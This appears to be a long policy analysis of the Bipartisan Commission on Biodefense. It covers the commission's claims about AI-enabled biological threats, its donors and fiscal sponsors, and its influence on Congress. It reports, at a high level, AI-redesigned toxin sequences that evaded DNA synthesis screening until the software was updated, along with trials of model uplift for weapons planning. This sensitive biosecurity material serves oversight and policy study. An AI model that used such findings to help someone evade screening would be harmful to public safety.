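The commission's most specific claim about AI is that each of the redesigned proteins that got past DNA screening "retained" its function. It cites *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), a paper by researchers from Microsoft and several other organizations, including companies that make or screen DNA.

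MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), reports that Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI to produce alternative versions of one toxin before a workshop in October 2023. They tested the sequences with four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all the sequences passed the screening. According to Microsoft's page on the later study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), thousands of variants went undetected.

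Before publishing, the researchers worked with the screening providers to update the software. The updated programs caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. The improvement was large, but the two tests used different sets of sequences, so the results don't show a rise from zero to 97 percent.

The commission left this out, although the title of the paper it cites refers to strengthening screening. Someone who read only the July 2026 update would think most screening programs still had the problem. The omission also weakened the commission's case, because what it left out is one of the best examples of the "adaptive" screening it wants the country to invest in.

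The commission's claim about function misdescribes the experiment. The redesigned proteins were computer predictions, and GlobalSpec reports that the team did not know how they would perform in the real world. Some might work, but a changed protein can easily lose the activity that made the original dangerous. The commission should have written that the proteins were predicted to keep their function.

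The commission is right that screening has to keep adapting. The updated programs still missed 3 percent of the most dangerous sequences, and an update protects only the companies that install it. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that a future attacker might design a harmful protein that isn't based on any known example. That would be a harder problem for today's software, which looks for known proteins of concern, including disguised ones.

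### The evidence for AI in defense

The commission expects AI to help with almost every part of biodefense. The evidence for this is uneven, and most of it comes from tests on computers or on paper.

The screening update is the strongest example because it improved software that companies already use to check orders. But the 97 percent figure comes from a test the researchers set up, and it doesn't measure how often the software has stopped a real attacker or how many harmless orders it now flags by mistake.

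For medical countermeasures, AI's clearest contribution is at the design stage. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the National Academies' announcement of their report, lists drug discovery among AI's existing uses and says that models can help design countermeasures by analyzing large amounts of data. Language models have also become good at some of this work. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on analyzing and designing RNA sequences, a task that 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning and biology had also attempted. *Section 2* reports that the model did better on average than three-quarters of them but did not consistently match the top tenth. A good design still has to work in cells, animals and people, and then be manufactured.

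Anthropic's September system card also describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those two teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other three beat one of them on every measure.

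This suggests that AI could help a government that has too few experts in a particular disease, which is a real problem in an emergency. But only five teams took part, and none of them grew any plants. All five had the model, so the exercise can't show how well they would have done without it, although seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

For outbreak detection, the commission cites BlueDot's early warning about Wuhan but no systematic results. A health department judging a detection system would need to know how many outbreaks it found, how much earlier than doctors it found them, and how many false alarms it raised. For forecasting, the basic test is whether a model beats a simple rule, such as assuming that next week will look like this week, during an outbreak that was not used to build the model. The commission gives no such figures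 for detection or forecasting.

The commission's request for secure access to advanced models addresses a real problem, because safeguards can get in the way of defenders too. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's filters to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much legitimate work. It kept its restrictions on subjects that have both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Many people in biodefense work on those subjects. They can apply for access to a less restricted model, an arrangement that Anthropic kept when it released its newest models in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

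### Is the threat overstated or understated?

People who think the threat is overstated can point to the laboratory trial. Access to the best models of the time, without safety filters, did not make beginners more likely to finish the work, even with eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Real attackers would also have to find their own equipment and materials and avoid attention. The redesigned toxins exist only as predictions, and the National Academies found important limits in the design tools. Skeptics can also argue that written tests are weak evidence of how much models would help with laboratory work.

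People who think the threat is understated reply that the trial is old. It ended in August 2025, and participants mostly used models that are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The trial could not rule out a twofold effect, which would matter a lot for an event that could kill thousands of people. It also studied beginners, whereas a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and use the rest of its output.

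They also doubt that safeguards will hold. In the desk study, about 90 percent of the people with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' restrictions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers and governments should either show that a model doesn't make dangerous biology easier or add much stronger protections before releasing it widely. OpenAI's results suggest that refusals have improved since then. But as the commission points out, anyone can download and modify an open model, after which the developer has no control over it.

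A member of the National Academies committee, writing in The Connected Ideas Project, called the truth "neither so dire nor so utopian". That was a fair summary in March 2025. It is still roughly right about complete beginners, but harder to defend for people with some training. The models' knowledge has grown a great deal, Anthropic's experts say the models save them time, and the company is no longer confident that its models are far from replacing rare specialists.

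The disagreement now depends mostly on whether better advice can make up for a lack of practical skill. More knowledge tests will not settle this. Three successive Mythos models from Anthropic have scored between 57 and 59 percent on the VCT, so the test barely distinguishes among them. A larger laboratory trial with current models, including a group of people who already have some experience, would be much more useful.

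### How the commission's claims hold up

The table judges the commission's main claims against this evidence. The first two columns cover both the 2024 Blueprint and the 2026 update.

| Claim | Year | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps more with designing a pathogen than with building or testing it | 2024 | Supported | AI helped beginners much more at a desk than in a laboratory |
| People with modest training make better weapons plans with AI | 2026 | Supported | Several trials agree, though some were very small |
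| Language models give meaningful guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen | 2026 | Mostly supported | Experts find the advice useful, but it contains errors that beginners miss |
| Commercial guardrails are not enough by themselves | 2026 | Supported | Users have got around them, and open models can run without them |
| AI shortens work that once took years of expertise and costly laboratories | 2026 | Partly supported | It saves experts time, but no trial here shows that it replaces a laboratory |
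| Most screening programs miss proteins that AI has redesigned | 2026 | Dated | True before the software update |
| The redesigned proteins kept their function | 2026 | Not shown | They were computer predictions |
| Biological AI models outperform every earlier method | 2026 | Partly supported | Strong for protein structures; no figures for pathogen evolution or surveillance |
| Bad actors may "soon" make a pathogen without touching anything | 2024 | Too vague to test | No date and no measure of success |
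| AI "fundamentally transforms" the biological threat | 2026 | Too vague to test | No statement of what would count as a transformation |

The commission wrote in 2024 that AI would help less with physical work than with design, two years before Hong and colleagues published the best evidence for this. It did not repeat this important qualification in 2026, when it had become more relevant.

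## Who hosts and pays for the commission?

The Atlantic Council has hosted the commission since September 2025. The commission's largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which has awarded it about $18.8 million since 2015. Coefficient Giving also funds work on the dangers of AI. Companies that sell vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests have also given money, but the commission does not publish the amounts.

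Several of these donors have reasons to like what the commission writes about AI, but the public evidence does not show that any donor changed the commission's position.

### How a fiscal sponsor works

For much of its history the commission has relied on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that raises and holds money for a project without charitable status. Donors pay the sponsor, which sends them tax receipts, keeps the accounts and is accountable to the tax authorities for the spending. It often employs the project's staff too. This saves a small group a lot of paperwork, but makes its finances hard to follow because they are part of a much larger organization's accounts.

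According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Support Us*, donors mail a check to New Venture Fund, a Washington charity that sponsors many projects, and write the commission's name on the memo line. New Venture Fund then provides the tax receipt.

### From the Hudson Institute to the Atlantic Council

The Hudson Institute was the commission's main host for its first decade. In *Groundbreaking study examines national biodefense vulnerabilities*, Hudson's 2015 announcement of the first Blueprint, its president, Kenneth Weinstein, said the idea of a national commission on bioterrorism came from his institute. Hudson called itself one of the panel's institutional sponsors. Open Philanthropy paid its 2016 grant through the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, another Washington-area research group, rather than through Hudson.

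Hudson was still the fiscal sponsor in May 2024, when the Commission thanked it in the new Blueprint. A year later, the Commission thanked its donors in its report on military biodefense but did not mention Hudson. New Venture Fund probably took over between the Blueprint and the move to the Atlantic Council, because the donation page that names the fund still lists Asha George as executive director, her old title.

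The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced its move to the Atlantic Council on September 25, 2025. It became an initiative of the Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, and George and her team moved with it. Shalala said the commission wanted to expand its work internationally and that the Council's global network made it an ideal home.

The announcement does not specify who employs the staff or receives the donations. The Council probably does both now. It is a charity, so a program inside it would not normally need a separate fiscal sponsor.

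Control over the reports is a little clearer. The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires donors to agree that the Council keeps control of the content and conclusions of any work they sponsor. The Council takes no positions as an institution, and its publications represent only their authors' views. The commission holds the copyright on its 2026 reports. These facts suggest that the commissioners and staff decide what to recommend. The policy would stop a donor from demanding a change, but an author could still avoid a subject that might upset a donor.

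### Grants from Open Philanthropy

The panel's earliest money all came from the biodefense industry. By February 2015, after two meetings, the panel had raised about $125,000 toward a budget of roughly $570,000, and it had to delay its third meeting for lack of money. Open Philanthropy then recommended a grant of $300,000, guessing that without more money the panel would cancel its last two meetings and try to publish a limited version of its report.

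The largest item in that first budget was $196,000 for honoraria (fees for taking part), at about $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event. Publicity took another $104,000 and salaries $102,500. Salaries rose to 49 percent of the 2016 budget, while honoraria for panel members made up 17 percent and public relations 16 percent. The announcements of later grants include no budgets, so they do not show whether donors still pay for the commissioners' time.

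The table lists the funder's eight known awards.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $300,000 | The panel's first report, meetings and publicity |
| August 2016 | $1,300,000 | Work through 2017, including getting recommendations adopted |
| February 2017 | $500,000 | Addition to the 2016 grant |
| January 2018 | $2,588,162 | General support for two years |
| February 2020 | $2,970,000 | General support, in two grants |
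| December 2021 | $1,350,000 | Support for the commission's work |
| July 2022 | $5,200,000 | Improving US biodefense policy, over two years |
| 2024 or 2025 | $4,600,000 | Improving US biodefense policy, in two grants over two years |
| Total | $18,808,162 | |

None of the stated purposes mentions AI. "General support" means the commission can spend the money on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support* (2020) describes that work as holding public meetings, publishing reports and reaching out to government. The date of the last award is uncertain because Open Philanthropy gives it as 2024 in *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support (2024)* and as 2025 in its list of grants.

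The commission depends heavily on this money. When the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022) announced the $5.2 million grant, Ridge called the funder's support "absolutely critical" to the commission's work with Congress and the administration. Neither he nor Lieberman explained in the announcement how the commission keeps its recommendations independent of the funder.

### Donors that sell vaccines, drugs and tests

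The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Sponsors / Donors* lists 18 past and current donors. The two current donors are Open Philanthropy and the vaccine maker Bavarian Nordic. The past donors include universities, foundations and several companies that could profit if the government followed the commission's advice.

| Donor | Relevant products | Related work by the commission |
|---|---|---|
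| Bavarian Nordic | Smallpox and mpox vaccine | A report on smallpox readiness |
| SIGA | Smallpox drug | The same report |
| Emergent | Anthrax and smallpox vaccines; botulism treatment | Calls for larger stockpiles and for treatments against toxins |
| Elusys Therapeutics | Anthrax treatment | Calls for more medical countermeasures |
| PharmAthene | Experimental anthrax vaccine | The same |
| Luminex | Tests for several pathogens at once | An Apollo Program priority for such tests |
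| Boehringer Ingelheim | Human medicines and animal vaccines | Reports on protecting agriculture |

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade association, was also a donor. Jim Greenwood was its president while he served on the commission. Emergent supported *Battling Biothreats* (2023), an FP Analytics report with a foreword by members of the commission.

These commercial interests are more direct than any donor's known interest in AI. The federal government is the main customer for many products against anthrax and smallpox, so a bigger stockpile could quickly increase sales. But a panel without industry funding would probably also recommend stockpiling vaccines against the best-known biological weapons. The list would be more useful if it included amounts and dates, because a small gift in 2015 and a large one in 2024 would create very different incentives.

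### What the public can and cannot find out

Open Philanthropy's grant pages are the best public record of the commission's finances. They give amounts, dates and sometimes the funder's doubts, but they are not fully independent, because the commission's staff reviewed several of them before publication.

The commission itself discloses much less. Its donor page is out of date and still lists Hudson as fiscal sponsor. The commission thanked its donors without naming them in its May 2026 toxins report, and its AI update two months later has no funding statement. The Atlantic Council's *about the commission* names no donors either.

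The Atlantic Council's yearly list of contributors, *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), puts Coefficient Giving in the top group, at $1 million or more, and Bavarian Nordic between $10,000 and $24,999. New Venture Fund gave between $100,000 and $249,999, which could be the commission's remaining money, transferred when the commission moved to the Council. But the list covers the whole Council and does not give the purpose of any gift, so any of these gifts may be unrelated to the commission.

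The same list includes many companies with an interest in AI policy. Amazon Web Services gave at least $500,000, Google at least $250,000, Microsoft and Meta at least $100,000 each, and the chipmaker Nvidia at least $50,000. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were to send speakers to the commission's AI meeting, are not on the list. Most of these gifts probably have no connection to biodefense, since the commission belonged to the Council for only the last three months of 2025.

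The Atlantic Council names donors who give $250 or more but lets some individuals remain anonymous. In 2025, seven anonymous donors gave at least $50,000 each. The 2025 donor list appeared in April 2026, so on the same schedule the public will not see gifts from 2026, the year AI became a priority, until spring 2027.

US law requires less disclosure than the Council provides voluntarily. A charity must make its annual tax return public, including its total income and spending, but it can remove its donors' names unless it is a private foundation. A project inside a larger charity doesn't file its own return. The commission can therefore legally keep its budget, its donors' names and the size of their gifts private.

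### Does the money affect what the commission says about AI?

The argument that the commission's main donor, Coefficient Giving, influenced it starts with the donor's interests. In a call for biosecurity proposals due May 11, 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for bad actors to pursue new biological weapons. It expected to award more than $100 million in biosecurity grants that year and wanted to spend faster. Within two months of the deadline, the commission had published its warnings about AI-designed toxins, held its AI meeting and made AI a priority.

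The commission also had a financial reason to stay close to this donor, because its latest two-year award was due to run out in 2026 or 2027. It adopted the AI priority at about the time it would need to think about a renewal. The two organizations also have close ties. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, investigated the 2020 grant before Open Philanthropy recommended it, and the commission thanked him by name in the 2024 Blueprint.

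Donors could also have indirect influence through research. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists three grants to SecureBio totaling $8 million. SecureBio helped develop the virology test that the commission cites in its AI update. A donor that funds both the research and the commission that cites it can affect the debate without requesting changes to either one's work.

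The timing of the grants is the best argument that they did not influence how the commission treats AI. By August 2022, the funder had awarded the commission about $14.2 million, and the commission had not yet published any passage presenting AI as a threat. In 2025, when the latest award was either new or still running, the commission mentioned AI only once, in passing. If the funder was paying for attention to AI, the results were slow and irregular. The argument is weaker if the funder's own concern about AI and biology grew over the same years, as it may have. But AI models also improved greatly in that time, which could have worried both organizations independently.

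The commission has also kept working on subjects that interest its main donor less. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 that it probably cared more than the commission did about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and less about weapons such as anthrax that do not spread between people. In 2026 the commission devoted a report to toxins, which are not infectious.

A donor can also choose groups that already agree with it. Its money then helps them publish more and reach more people without changing their opinions. This may be the most likely explanation, since Open Philanthropy supported most of the panel's 2015 recommendations before it renewed its funding. Such funding can still make a view look more widely shared than it is.

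The five-page AI update contains passages that suit several different groups, so a match with one group's interests proves little about that group's influence. Its warnings suit a donor worried about AI, and its support for faster drug and vaccine design suits companies that make medicines. The update could also suit AI developers, because the commission notes that no federal rule makes them test for biological risks before releasing a model, but asks for investment in testing rather than for such a rule.

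Stronger evidence of donor influence would be a grant agreement that required work on AI, or a draft that changed after a donor commented on it. Open Philanthropy's most detailed account of its funding decisions describes a looser relationship. In 2016 it recommended a $1.3 million grant before the panel had chosen which three to five recommendations to promote. Its main concern was that it did not know how well the panel's choices would match its own priorities.

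## What access does the commission have to Congress, and has it moved AI policy?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has good access to Congress, but no public evidence shows that it has changed a law or executive order on AI. Its best claim to influence is the national biodefense strategy, which it called for in 2015 and Congress soon required. Before the commission made its main recommendation on AI, lawmakers had already introduced a similar bill. Another panel, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), has closer ties to the bills that came later.

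### Ways of reaching Congress

The commission's most obvious advantage is that most of its members are former legislators, so they know how Congress works and some of the people still there. Their ties to the Senate are weaker, because Tom Daschle is the only former senator among them and he left in 2005.

The commission's director, Asha George, has also spoken for it at two or more House hearings since 2023. She testified on February 1, 2023, before an Energy and Commerce subcommittee that was looking into how to investigate the origins of pandemics, and in September 2025 at the House hearing on agroterrorism. Neither hearing was about AI. Gerald Parker, one of the commission's ex officio advisers in 2024, testified to the House panel on the coronavirus pandemic, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes him as an associate dean at Texas A&M University, so counting him would exaggerate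 the commission's access.

The commission hears from officials at its public meetings, and some speakers have later gained power. Ron Klain, who had coordinated the White House response to Ebola, told the commission in May 2017 that the president would probably face a catastrophic outbreak. Klain was White House chief of staff when George quoted him to Congress in 2023.

Private briefings are much less well documented. In the 2024 Blueprint, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thanks members of Congress and their staff for putting many of its earlier recommendations into legislation, but the acknowledgment does not identify which ones.

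The commission also does some of Congress's drafting work, since it usually names the law to amend. Its 2024 hearing handbook lists committees, witnesses and questions for each recommendation. For AI, the commission suggests six committees and six witnesses. The witnesses include the president's science adviser, the heads of two research agencies and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, but nobody from an AI company. The four questions cover the use of language models to plan attacks, safeguards, federal efforts to reduce the risk, and research priorities. None is about whether Congress should adopt Recommendation 10, so a committee could hold the hearing as planned without discussing the law the commission wants.

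### How this differs from lobbying

Lobbying has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech, where it covers anyone who presses Congress for a law. Federal disclosure law mainly covers people who contact officials for a paying client. Tax law allows a charity to do a limited amount of lobbying, such as urging legislators to support a particular proposal. Publishing nonpartisan research, or giving advice that a committee requests in writing, usually doesn't count toward that limit.

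Most of the commission's visible work is of this second kind. But a report that asks Congress to amend a named act comes close to lobbying, and a commissioner who called a former colleague to ask for a vote would probably be lobbying, which could still be legal within the limit. The commission's announcement *Commission Executive Director Dr. Asha M. George to Testify Before House Subcommittee* (2025) lists a press contact from Avoq, a public affairs firm, but this shows only that the commission had help with the media.

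Registered lobbyists must disclose their clients and the issues they work on, but a private advisory panel does not have to publish a list of the offices it visits.

### How Congress came to require a biodefense strategy

The national biodefense strategy is the commission's clearest success. The main steps were:

1. In October 2015, the first Blueprint called for a single strategy to replace a collection of separate federal policies.
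2. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded the panel $1.3 million, partly to get its recommendations adopted.
3. Congress required a strategy in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017.
4. The first Trump administration issued the strategy in 2018.
5. The Biden administration issued a new version in 2022.

The timing makes it plausible that the commission helped, and it had a specific proposal ready, respected former officials to promote it, and money to pay for the effort. But timing does not prove that the commission caused the result. Stronger evidence would be a sponsor who credited the panel, or wording in the act that came from the Blueprint. The commission had good reason to take credit in its own handbook, but it wrote there only that the act required the strategies.

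Congress also had other reasons to act. Ebola had spread through West Africa in 2014 and 2015. In the 2024 preface, the commission's chairs listed four earlier national commissions on security, terrorism, intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and complained that federal efforts were still fragmented years after they had all reported. The debate over coordination therefore predated the panel, which may have hastened a law that Congress would have passed eventually.

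The success was also incomplete because Congress required a document but did not create the strong leadership the commission wanted behind it. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, published in September 2026, still calls for the president to put the national security advisor in charge and update the 2022 strategy. It warns that AI could help create new pathogens, but none of its six proposed steps is specifically about AI.

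Meanwhile, the White House has fewer people to carry out a biosecurity strategy. About 30 people worked on biological security there by the end of the Biden administration. After cuts in 2025, at times nobody there worked only on that subject, according to *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, an August 2026 Jerusalem Post summary of reporting by The Washington Post.

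The episode does show how biodefense proposals become law. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members attach many smaller measures to it. Recommendation 10 would amend the act for 2021, which required a yearly analysis of federal biodefense spending. That analysis is close to the unified budget the commission wants. The White House budget office produced the first one in January 2023, but the commission complained the following year that it had not yet affected any spending decisions.

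### Did Congress take up Recommendation 10?

The most useful record of the bills is an appendix by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. It lists representative bills on biosecurity and AI from January 2023 to August 2026 and shows whether each had reached a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. None of the listed bills would give the interagency AI committee the work the commission proposed for it.

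In 2023, the year before the Blueprint, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw introduced the bill closest to the commission's AI recommendations, the AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. It would have required the federal government to assess how people might misuse AI in biology, identify the capabilities that would enable misuse, and examine safeguards such as limits on data and on the release of models. Announcing the bill, Eshoo warned that AI could help someone design new lethal agents or bring back old ones, according to Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*. She did not join the commission until September 2025, so the commission may have taken ideas on this subject from Congress.

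Eshoo's bill never reached a markup. A later Senate bill from Ted Budd and Edward Markey had not reached one by August 2026 either. It would direct the Department of Health and Human Services to write a strategy on AI and public health. That strategy would resemble the risk reduction strategy in Recommendation 10, but it would have a different lead agency and also cover AI's benefits.

Pandemic preparedness law was another possible route. A Senate bill to renew it went through markup in the 2023–2024 Congress but did not reach a floor vote, and a broader health bill introduced in 2025 includes parts of the renewal. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues do not mention AI in their summary of either bill. The commission has experience with this law through Susan Brooks, who worked on the 2019 renewal, but its AI recommendation has not been added to the law.

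The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 is more promising. Section 1654 would require the secretary of defense to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, according to the NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). The Pentagon could not buy models inconsistent with the framework. The section is narrower than Recommendation 10 because it covers only one department, but it has more force because developers could lose sales by failing to meet the standard, whereas the commission's interagency committee would only report to Congress.

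The commission had asked for a risk framework two years earlier, so the two may be connected, but nothing public confirms it. The commission missed a good opportunity to make the case itself when it left AI out of its 2025 recommendations on military biodefense.

The NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists no matching provision in the House committee's version, but it does list a program to set up cloud laboratories for the Pentagon, at least one of them for biotechnology. A separate bill, the Cloud LAB Act, would address the commission's worry about malicious customers by requiring identity checks and records of experiments, but it had not reached a markup by August 2026.

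In Recommendation 10, the commission proposed finding ways to restrict the use of dangerous biological research in AI models. Many lawmakers want nearly the opposite for research data. Three recent bills would make more biological data ready for AI, through a national data portal, common standards and a program to sequence organisms on public land. The two aims are compatible in principle, because most biological data is harmless. In December 2025, Pannu (2025) spoke to the same Energy and Commerce subcommittee that had heard George in 2023. She asked it to have the White House science office write rules for sensitive biological data, and she also asked for a law on gene synthesis.

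### Synthesis screening

Congress and the White House have acted more on synthesis screening than on any other subject where the commission's AI and biodefense proposals overlap. The commission called for screening in 2021, 2022 and 2024, at first for reasons other than AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for stronger biological safeguards and was followed in 2024 by a policy on screening the customers of companies that sell genetic material.

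President Trump revoked the 2023 order. In a May 2025 order on biological research, however, he told the White House science office to add enforcement to the 2024 policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The order also called for a strategy to cover buyers without federal funding, whom the commission's 2024 plan would have left out. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan highlighted screening as a safeguard. The revised policy was due in August 2025, but The Jerusalem Post reported that it still had not appeared a year later.

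Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the main current bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January 2026. It would have the secretary of commerce require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. It would also create a place to test biosecurity tools and have the White House review federal oversight of biological risks within 90 days. By August, the Senate Commerce Committee had not held a markup on the bill.

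The public evidence links this bill to the NSCEB. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) write in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, a Federation of American Scientists post, that an NSCEB recommendation partly inspired the bill. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton's office listed the NSCEB first among the endorsers, followed by a research consortium and four companies. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is not on that list. The office also mentioned broad support from researchers without naming them, so the omission does not mean that the commission opposed the bill.

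Other groups made the AI argument too. Rocco reports in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, endorsed the bill because AI makes it easier to design and acquire dangerous sequences.

In its July 2026 AI update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites a June open letter in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and others supported mandatory screening. But the commission asks only for investment in better screening and does not mention the bill, which had been in committee for more than five months.

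### How strong are the links?

The table uses three labels. A link is documented if a sponsor, an official or an independent account credits the commission. It is plausible if the commission asked and the government later did, or seriously considered, something similar. It is absent if neither the Harvard list nor the reported executive actions include a matching step, or if the government acted first.

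| Commission's request | Closest government step | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee to study AI and biology (10a, 2024) | Eshoo and Crenshaw's bill, from 2023 | Absent |
| Framework for assessing AI risk (10b, 2024) | Section 1654 of the Senate's 2027 defense bill | Plausible |
| Strategy to reduce AI risk (10c, 2024) | Budd and Markey's bill on AI and public health | Plausible, but weak |
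| Limits on dangerous research in AI models (10c, 2024) | None | Absent |
| Machine learning for postal investigators (6c, 2024) | None | Absent |
| AI-based models in drug regulation (16b, 2024) | None | Absent |
| Synthesis screening (2021, 2022 and 2024) | The 2024 policy, the 2025 order and the 2026 bill | Plausible |
| Testing of AI models before release (2026) | Senate bills from 2024 and 2025 | Absent |

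None of the links is documented. The two most substantial plausible links have other likely explanations, since the NSCEB, AI policy groups and some synthesis companies all wanted similar things.

The commission asked for investment in testing AI models only in July 2026 (last row), after senators had already proposed making testing compulsory. Mitt Romney and other senators had proposed a federal office to review advanced models before release, and in 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program at the Department of Energy. Both bills cover biological weapons among other dangers.

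It is too early to judge the rest of the July update. If the White House acts on AI and biology, the commission's influence will be hard to separate from that of the AI companies. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI had held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and about half a dozen agencies by August 2026.

### The commission that Congress created

The NSCEB has better access to Congress than the private commission. It belongs to the legislative branch, and sitting members of both houses serve on it with outside experts. Its chair, Senator Todd Young, can introduce a bill himself, while the private commission has to persuade a member of Congress to do so. Young is a sponsor of five of the biotechnology bills in the Harvard list, including the three on biological data.

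The NSCEB also gave Congress policy options on AI and biology earlier, in January 2024, four months before the Blueprint came out (NSCEB, 2024). One option was an international working group on the subject, perhaps within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries.

That May, a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI legislation in which they encouraged committees to consider the NSCEB's recommendations. Young was one of the group's leaders, according to the NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Applauds Bipartisan Driving US Innovation*. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which released its Blueprint the same month, had no comparable ally in the group.

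Access has not guaranteed results, however. None of Young's five bills had reached a markup by August 2026. The NSCEB's announcements about the defense bills are weak evidence that it influenced those bills, because they list provisions it likes without showing who wrote them. Of all 29 biosecurity entries on the Harvard list, seven had reached a markup and only two a floor vote. These figures understate what Congress has done, because it can put a measure into a larger act without a separate vote. It did this in 2025 with the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal contracts with certain Chinese biotechnology companies.

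The private Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has a few advantages over the NSCEB. It can continue as long as donors support it, while the NSCEB is temporary. It may also be freer to criticize Congress. Its hearing handbook says that 88 committees and subcommittees share responsibility for homeland security and that most will not give up any of it. Legislators who sit on those committees might hesitate to sign such a statement.

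The two groups also exchange ideas. Joe Buccina, the NSCEB's policy and research director, spoke at the private commission's meeting in July 2025. The private commission could therefore influence a bill through the NSCEB, which has better access to Congress, but outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will choose the committee chairs when the new Congress meets in January. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will expire. If that happens to the Cotton–Klobuchar screening bill and the Budd–Markey bill on AI and public health, their supporters will have to reintroduce them and start over in committee. The Pentagon's AI framework will survive the change in Congress if the final defense act for 2027 keeps Section 1654.

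Sponsors can revive a bill that expires. A proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop technical standards for synthesis screening passed through a markup in the 2023–2024 Congress but then expired. The same Republican and a different Democrat reintroduced it in the next Congress, where it passed through another markup. Both Senate bills also have a sponsor from each party, which should make them easier to revive under new chairs.

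The commission is reasonably well prepared for the change in party control because its former legislators include both Republicans and Democrats. Fred Upton, a Republican who once chaired Energy and Commerce, will probably be less useful there with Democrats in charge. Eshoo may become the commission's most valuable member on AI, since she is a Democrat, left the House only in January 2025, and has written bills on both AI risk and gene synthesis. The NSCEB is less well prepared because Young is a Republican and his party will be in the minority.

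January is also a good time for the commission to press its proposals on how Congress organizes itself, because new chairs can create subcommittees and set their agendas most easily at the start of a Congress. The commission wants a congressional working group on biodefense, subcommittees that specialize in the subject, and yearly briefings on biological threats. A biodefense subcommittee could give AI more regular attention than the commission's current plan, which spreads AI hearings across six full committees.

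The new majority will have less control over executive action. President Trump can veto its bills, and his science office is still responsible for the overdue screening policy. But Democratic chairs could call officials to explain the delay, and the commission's handbook already lists questions for them.
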